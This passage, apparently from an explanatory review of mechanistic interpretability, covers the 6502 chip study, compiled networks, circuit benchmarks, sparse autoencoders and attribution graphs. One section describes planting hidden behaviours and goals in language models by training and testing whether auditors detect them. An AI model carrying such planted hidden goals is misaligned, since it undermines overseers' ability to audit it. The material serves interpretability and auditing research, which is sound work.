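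That conclusion is false, although the experiment is sound. The transistor is part of a general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, that Donkey Kong needs while starting up and the other two games do not. A fourth game might need it too. The game is a list of instructions in memory, and no part of the processor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from ablation if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step.

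Jonas and Kording next drew tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity changes with a stimulus. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the pixel that the game had last drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightness levels. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these, and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The curves probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

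Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, which wrongly suggests that transistors act independently. Assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how 64 transistors behaved together. Brain recordings show the same pattern. Activity averaged over areas of the chip also had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

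Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. Jonas and Kording applied it to five areas of the chip and got mixed results. It correctly showed the instruction decoder influencing the status bits, and the registers influencing the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

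The most successful method was dimensionality reduction, which summarises many recordings as a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders to six signals and compared these with 25 signals they knew the chip used. Two of the six matched the two phases of the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real discoveries, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already had the list of known signals. Knowing that a chip has a clock also explains very little about how it runs a program.

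### How far the result carries over

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and far more of a brain is active at once. The simulation also covered only the start of each game, so many of the chip's functions were never used, and the methods were mostly textbook ones. But the chip should have been easier to analyse than a brain, since it is small, has only one type of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time. Jonas and Kording therefore saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

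*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that common methods for interpreting neural networks lack one too. The clock result supports the claim about the 6502 study, because the data became informative only when Jonas and Kording compared them with signals they already knew.

The second half is less certain, because ablation affects a trained network differently from a processor. In Olah's comparison, the architecture corresponds to the processor and the weights to the program. Disabling a transistor damages equipment that every program shares, whereas ablating a neuron removes part of the program itself. A network could therefore really contain a part that serves only one task. An analyst can also give a network thousands of inputs that all require the same operation, the kind of experiment Jonas and Kording wished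 for. To find out whether these advantages are enough, researchers need networks whose workings they know.

### Networks compiled from programs

One way to get a network whose workings are known is to write the program first. Tracr, released in 2023, is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in a text, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. An MLP marks each x with a 1, and then an attention head averages the marks up to the current position.

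| Letter | Mark from the MLP | Average from the attention head |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/2 |

The weights of a compiled network differ greatly from those of a trained one, so a method could succeed on a compiled network by relying on features that trained networks lack. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, reduces this problem by training new networks to imitate the internal workings of compiled ones. The training pushes parts of the new network to play the same roles as their compiled counterparts, and penalises any contribution from parts that have no counterpart. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks, but researchers still know which parts contribute to the output and what each one does.

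Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks to test AI agents as analysts. They told each agent which components formed the network's circuit and asked it what those components did. The agent observed each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening on the network. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at classifying components, putting 79% of the 163 in the correct one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the whole network's purpose, with 83% correct.

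The agents' written explanations were weaker. The best average score for describing a component's specific role was 0.59 out of 1, so agents often identified the type of operation a component performed but got the details wrong. Their first guesses were usually reasonable, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or faulty code. Khan and colleagues left out two networks for a well-known task because an agent might have memorized the published answer. All the models they tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, which identified Breakout from its weights.

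### Which connections belong to the network circuit

Khan and colleagues told their agents where the network circuit was, which analysts normally have to find out. The task they left out is often used to test this step. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with Mary. An analyst can use activation patching to find the connections responsible. This method replaces an activation with the value it has when the model reads a different sentence, then measures how much the answer changes.

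In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of ranking a network's connections by importance. They used the InterpBench approach to train one network with a known mechanism for the name task, then applied each method to it. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection inside the known circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

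They also tested the methods on GPT-2, where nobody has a certain answer. There they used a measure called faithfulness. It replaces everything outside a proposed network circuit and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where each term is the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one, with the circuit intact, nothing intact, or everything intact. If the full network's preference is 4, the empty one's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 0.75. The GPT-2 scores below measure how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

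| Method | Known network (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation to patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| More careful approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Approximate patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Similarity between connected parts, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the network whose right connections were known. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of this. It also tests each connection separately, although removing two together can have a different effect from removing each alone. One known network is too little evidence to rank the methods, but the result shows that a good faithfulness score on GPT-2 doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right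 connections.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined faithfulness scores. They took published circuits for four language-model tasks and the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks, and exchanged some of the parts to make altered versions of the same size. They then compared versions in pairs, counting as better the one whose answers agreed more often with the full network's on new prompts, and checked whether it also had the higher faithfulness score.

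The score often ranked the worse version higher, and how often depended heavily on what replaced the missing signals. On a task about comparing years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. When Geng and colleagues compared the outputs of four automatic search methods on the language-model tasks, using replacements from other prompts, the error rates were between 13.2% and 24.4%. A better search cannot fix this, because the score would still rank the wrong result higher.

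Their explanation is that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts are not running under normal conditions. When they restored selected original signals in 100 cases where the wrong version had won, the ranking reversed in 96. But they also judged the better version by running it with replaced signals, which tests whether it behaves like the full network but doesn't directly test whether it uses the same mechanism.

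How finely an analyst defines the circuit can also inflate results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the core network circuit had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model, when only its selected connections stayed active. Accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when every outgoing connection stayed active for any component with at least one selected connection. Two papers could therefore report very different success for the same circuit.

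### Looking for a carried one

In the benchmark's other half, the task is to find where a network stores the intermediate results of a proposed algorithm. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 gets 12 from the last digits and carries a one, while 30 + 47 has no carry. If a network stores the carry somewhere, copying that value from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32.

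Even in the best layer, the most successful method for Meta's Llama 3.1 produced the predicted answer in only 65% of trials. For Google's Gemma 2, all the methods performed at chance. Results were much better on multiple-choice questions, where the proposed intermediate value is the position of the correct option. There the method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm reached between 91% and 100% in its best layer, depending on the model. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features out of many, did no better than ordinary neurons.

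The result for addition may be poor because the methods missed the carry, or because these language models add without one. Mueller and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. With a compiled network, one could check the source program to see whether it uses a carry.

Outside teams later competed on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects each helped to find network circuits. More flexible, nonlinear methods did substantially better at finding intermediate values.

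### Jane Street's hand-built network

Another of Jane Street's public puzzles shows what a complete explanation of a network can look like. The firm published all the weights of a network with about 2,500 layers. The network answered 0 to almost any text, and solvers had to work out what it did. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, Jane Street's account of the puzzle, follows a university student named Alex.

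Alex saw at once that nobody had trained the network, because every weight was a whole number. He started from the output, where three neurons compare each byte v of a 16-byte number with a fixed value x. They compute ReLU(v − x − 1), ReLU(v − x) and ReLU(v − x + 1), and the last layer adds these with weights 1, −2 and 1.

| Value of v | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Weighted sum |
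|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x + 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The sum is 1 only when v equals x. With a bias of −15, the network outputs 1 only when all 16 bytes match, so the other layers had to be calculating a 16-byte number from the text.

Alex spent days trying to solve the rest by brute force. He merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated others, which reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. A program for solving logical constraints simplified it further but couldn't solve it. He made progress only when he asked what kind of function a person would choose for a puzzle like this. It had to be hard to reverse, which suggested a hash function, a standard procedure that turns a text into a number of fixed length. The widths of the layers also followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, as if the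 network were doing 32 rounds of the same calculation. He entered some texts into the network and calculated several common hashes of each text separately. Only the MD5 hashes matched the network.

Alex then discovered that the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He matched its neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. Explaining this bug is better evidence that he understood the network than solving the puzzle, because Jane Street had not put the bug there on purpose. The solution to the puzzle was a pair of English words, which he found by trying combinations from a large enough list.

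The same steps would be much harder on a trained network. In about 1,500 of the puzzle's layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value, and Alex could merge them safely because all the numbers were integers. The blocks repeated because a person had implemented a procedure with repeated rounds. That procedure had a public specification, so once Alex had guessed its name, he could check the network against the specification variable by variable. He also knew that somebody had built the network to be solvable. Designers' habits give the same kinds of help to someone analysing a chip.

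*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes two smaller puzzles that use trained networks. The researcher Stephen Casper published the networks and challenged people to explain each one and find the rule that had labelled its training examples. The solvers found both rules, and tested their explanation of one network by intervening on it. The ground truth is weaker here than in a compiled network, because someone who knows the labelling rule still doesn't know how the network learned to apply it.

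### Behaviours planted by training

Researchers often plant a behaviour in a large language model by further training, then test whether an analyst can find it. They call such a model a "model organism". Earlier results were encouraging, as auditors recovered secret words and hidden goals.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this success depended on how the model acquired the behaviour. They trained small language models to show three harmless behaviours: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of detecting the behaviours from the models' activations on mostly unrelated text.

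Detection success varied greatly between models that behaved alike. No training method consistently produced the easiest models, but habits that Szablewski and colleagues mixed into a model's normal training were often among the hardest to detect. Habits that a new model picked up by training on another model's answers were usually harder still. A high detection rate on standard test models therefore partly reflects how researchers made them. Behaviours that arise without anyone planting them may resemble the harder cases more closely than the standard models do.

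### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods also need testing on systems where there is nothing to find, such as random networks. The paper describes a simple classifier trained on the activations of a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. The classifier could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the model had learned nothing about films or opinions.

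Ahmed ran a similar control when he tested how Claude reads weights. He scrambled the values within each part of an image classifier, which cut its accuracy to 7.78%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Claude still named CIFAR-10 as its best guess for the training data, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. The arrangement of the weights therefore affected Claude's confidence, but Claude could reach the same answer without the original arrangement.

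Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, systematically compared sparse autoencoders trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and they scored the explanation by how well it predicted which words would activate the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

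The explanations may still be correct. A random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to find and describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random pattern, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few in random networks, a difference the scores did not reflect.

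*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each kind accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders deliberately left partly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

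Running the same method on a randomized copy of the network takes little work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar. The paper reports that tests like the one for the carried 1 can produce explanations of random networks. This makes the gains from more flexible methods harder to judge, since a method that can fit more networks can also fit more wrong explanations.

### Several explanations of one network

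Even when a network has learned its task perfectly, more than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which appeared twice in the one-bit adder. The network had only two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, so they could try every possibility.

They first removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 smaller networks inside the original that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each as logic gates. Each smaller network had an average of about 536 interpretations that agreed with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

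A simpler invented network shows how this can happen. Its output is 0.5 + 0.5 × (neuron 1) − 1.5 × (neuron 2) − 0.5 × (neuron 3).

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who counts neuron 1 as "on" at a value of 1 or more will conclude that it detects at least one input, and that the network outputs 1 when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Another analyst, who counts it as "on" only at 2, will conclude that it detects both inputs, and that the network outputs 1 when none of the three neurons is on. Both accounts are right for all four input combinations. This could not happen with the XOR gates in the adder, because each wire in a chip is either high or low and the designers decided where the boundary lies.

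Interventions can help here. If the second analyst sets neuron 1 to 2 while only one input is 1, the output should become 0, but it becomes 1.5. However, Méloux and colleagues also ran this kind of test on their own network, starting from two different algorithms for XOR. They looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps and checked them by swapping values between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

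The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations based on smaller networks from 38 to 910,000. No network tested had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest did not resolve the ambiguity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves very little evidence for ruling out explanations. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when the networks had to learn up to four logical functions at once. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 smaller networks that did the same job. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

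Rejewski's 26 solutions for each drum were all versions of one wiring, but the explanations of the XOR network attribute different computations to the neurons. Méloux and colleagues point out that these differences may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control what a network does, as long as the explanation works for that purpose. The differences matter more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

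## Finding the parts of a trained neural network

An analyst with a chip's netlist can treat each gate as a unit, even before she knows its purpose. A trained network also has visible parts (neurons, attention heads and layers), but describing them one by one explains little of what the network computes, so she first has to find better units.

### Why neurons, heads and layers are poor units

A NAND gate computes the same simple function wherever designers put it, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short description covers it. Attention heads have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues add that looking at which words a head attends to can be misleading. Layers are too coarse to serve as the parts because each does many things at once, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

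Chip analysts also look for modules in places where few wires cross. An ordinary neural network has no such places, because each neuron receives every output of the previous stage. Olah says that weights mean nothing until the analyst knows what they connect, except in transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. Unlike most networks, these transformers have operations simple enough to describe directly in terms of the words going in and coming out.

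### A network that adds by going round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered a small network almost completely and found that the most useful units for describing it were waves. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

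This kind of addition works like a clock. If the numbers are spaced evenly round a circle, turning by a and then by b ends at a + b, and passing the top subtracts 113. The network represents each number a by its position on such a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the position goes round the circle as a increases from 0 to 113.

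The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two positions, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every problem, so fixed weights can hold them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, and the angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns.

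With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network uses five frequencies and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, three of the possible answers to 60 + 70 would score as follows.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
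| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone hardly distinguishes 25 from 17, but the other four do.

The first clue was a regular repetition, as it had been for Tutte with Tunny. Tom Lieberum noticed that the network's activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength in the weights that turn each number into activations, and the rest of the network used five of those six.

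The weights leading from the neurons to the answers gave more direct evidence. Nanda and colleagues could rebuild them from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55%. If the network uses the algorithm, these weights should pick out cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the neurons' activations. Those functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the quantities the weights picked out. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

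Ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the error substantially, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the network gave no additional wrong answers.

The explanation also showed why performance had improved quite suddenly during training. The network got its training examples right early on but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network with and without the five frequencies, and found that the circular method had been developing gradually since about the 1,400th pass. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with that method.

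Few explanations of a trained network have this much support, but the conditions were unusually good. The analysts knew the exact task and could run all 12,769 inputs. They still needed what they call significant manual effort, and about 5% of the variation in the network's scores remains unexplained. Knowing the task would not have been enough to identify the network's algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers can learn the same task with a second algorithm, called "Pizza", instead of this one, called "Clock".

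### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use programs to search for features because nobody can run a language model on every possible text and look for regularities by eye. Older methods such as dimensionality reduction, which Jonas and Kording tried on the 6502, can find at most as many directions as there are neurons, so they will miss some features if a network stores more than that in superposition. The most popular alternative in early 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues, was sparse dictionary learning, and its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder.

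A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network. Its input, x, is the list of activations in one layer of the network under study while that network processes one token (a word or part of a word). Its first layer turns x into a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero, and its second layer tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the two sets of weights, over a very large number of tokens, to make a single quantity as small as possible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives its general form as

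L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sparsity(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, often by adding up their values, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of entries to be active.

In the earlier example of two neurons representing dogs, bicycles and writing, a picture containing only a bicycle gives the activations −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder can rebuild these exactly with one entry of 1 in the bicycle direction, or with two entries for the neurons themselves, 0.5 for "neuron 1, negative" and 0.87 for "neuron 2, positive". The entries add up to 1 in the first case and 1.37 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the bicycle direction.

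When training is finished, the analyst has a dictionary of directions and a short list of the ones active on each token. The directions have no names, so a person or another language model has to read the passages in which each one is most active and guess what the passages have in common.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Sparse autoencoders do not rebuild activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rebuilt GPT-4's activations using a dictionary of 16 million entries and put them back into the model. It then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Other researchers found that much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activations, so it is not just noise. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but a dictionary with one entry for every example would explain nothing.

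The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. For the same network, autoencoders trained on ordinary web-style text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. This counts against researchers' hope that the method would find the network's basic units, which should not change with the autoencoder's training text.

A larger dictionary can also divide a feature that a smaller one kept whole, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a single entry for punctuation marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Commas are a real category, and a finer description is not necessarily wrong.

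Feature absorption is harder to defend. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a dictionary with one entry for female names and another for the name Lily. Both should be active when Lily appears. But if the Lily direction already includes what female names have in common, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by activating only the Lily entry. The general entry then comes to mean "female name except for Lily", and an analyst using it to detect when the network is processing a female name would miss every occurrence of Lily.

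More training would not fix splitting and absorption, because the training objective rewards them. *C²R* (2026) analyses a simplified dictionary of two entries and proves that the usual penalties favour splitting and absorption over keeping each concept whole, even when the activations are reconstructed equally well either way. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies another cause of splitting. Some features take several numbers to describe, and an autoencoder that can use fewer entries than that at once can keep the error low only by splitting them. The circle in the addition network is one such feature, since a position on it needs both a cosine and a sine. An autoencoder limited to one active entry would have to cover the circle with many separate directions.

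Both papers propose changes to the objective, but it would still be hard to tell whether a new dictionary was better. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2026) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, many of them interpretable. They acknowledge that the set is incomplete and that they cannot rigorously check whether it captures the model's computations. The tests on random networks and artificial activations justify that caution.

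### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary would list only the active features, without showing how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to find those connections in Anthropic's language models.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features, few of them active at once, and its training balances accuracy against sparsity. But instead of rebuilding its own input, it predicts the outputs of the network's MLPs in the same layer and all later ones. Its features can therefore take the place of the MLPs, and the resulting network is called a replacement model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

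A replacement model only approximates the original. For a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens, and add the MLP output that the features did not predict. This added output appears in the results as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. A program calculates these effects and draws them as an attribution graph, in which the nodes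 are mostly features and the arrows are effects. It then removes the least important nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The analyst labels the remaining nodes and groups similar features by hand.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes correctly with 95. The graph shows two main kinds of calculation in parallel. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which supports answers ending in 5. On other paths, features for the approximate size of the two numbers support a total around 92. The answer 95 ends in the right digit and is about the right size, so it gets the most support.

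To test this, the analysts inhibited groups of features in Haiku itself, reversing the sign of their activations. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Inhibiting the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but left the last digit mostly intact. These results support the claim that the paths are separate. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 could be explained by Haiku adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

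In this account, no step carries a one from the last column to the next. Mueller and colleagues looked for a carry in models other than Haiku, but Haiku's graph makes it more plausible that those models also add without one.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a more demanding test. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the graph has features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers inhibited these and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. Inhibition can spoil an answer for many reasons, but a wrongly identified feature is much less likely to produce the right answer to a different question.

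### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic adds that understanding a graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

Some of the failures follow from fixing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to features that were active on the correct option, but it did not show the interesting part, how the model had picked out that option. In another case, a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, nobody could trace where the model's refusal had come from, because error nodes accounted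 for almost everything at the start of the graph.

Feature splitting is a problem here too. The analysts wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Therefore, someone has to group the features by hand, and it is difficult to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also works on another.

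The labels are another source of error. In arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots revealed numerous mistakes in labels they had based only on examples of text. For instance, they had taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where no complete plot is possible.

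The intervention tests are also less precise than the graphs. The analysts usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted the effect of ablating the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. A graph can therefore be right about individual steps but unreliable about a long chain of them.

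Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, so people outside the company can now make such graphs for models whose weights are available.

### Decomposing the weights

A network's mechanisms are in its weights and operate on its activations. Several groups have therefore tried to divide the weights into parts directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) did this for a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

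A network keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. The method approximates each matrix W as a sum of very simple ones, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, v, and adds a corresponding amount in another direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

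A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the training objective has to select a useful split. It favours splits in which the subcomponents add up to the original weights, each does as little as possible, and only a few are necessary for any one token. A second small network estimates which subcomponents are necessary for each token.

The hardest requirement is that removing any combination of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, fully or partly, should not change the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would wrongly count both as unused. Removing only one would change the score and reveal the mistake. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output the most.

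The finished split had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and the model needed about 205 of them, or 2.1%, for an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the model predicted text when they kept or weakened different subcomponents. The last column compares the result with earlier stages of the original model's training.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Share of training needed to reach that error |
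|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The necessary subcomponents therefore preserve most of the model's ability, but lose what it learned in the later, slower part of training. Deliberately searching for a harmful combination does much more damage. After 20 steps of search, the output had changed moderately, and after 160 it bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but they do not claim to have reached the right level of resistance.

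The method also works on attention layers, which is a clear advantage over attribution graphs. Its subcomponents there typically span several heads, which fits the evidence that heads are the wrong units. Two subcomponents, for example, work together to detect the word "it" with a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing a few of its weights by hand, which would be difficult with features that exist only in a replacement model.

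The weight method's lead over transcoders is less certain. When each method used its normal training objective, the weight method predicted text better with the same number of active parts. The lead disappeared when the objectives were matched, although the transcoders performed worse on tests they had not been trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues call their subcomponents candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes a realistic network has true mechanisms.

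Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine the two approaches and apply them to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They split weights and activations together, tying each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which narrows down the many possible ways to split a matrix. They used this method to recover mechanisms behind choosing between Mary and John. But a badly chosen set of features could then also distort the account of the weights.

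### Training networks that are easier to take apart

Researchers can try to train a network to contain the kind of clues that chip designers leave. Sharkey and colleagues list several attempts, such as allowing only a few neurons to be active at once or rewarding connections between neurons that are close together. Many of the attempts to make activations interpretable produced weaker networks, and superposition often came back in another form.

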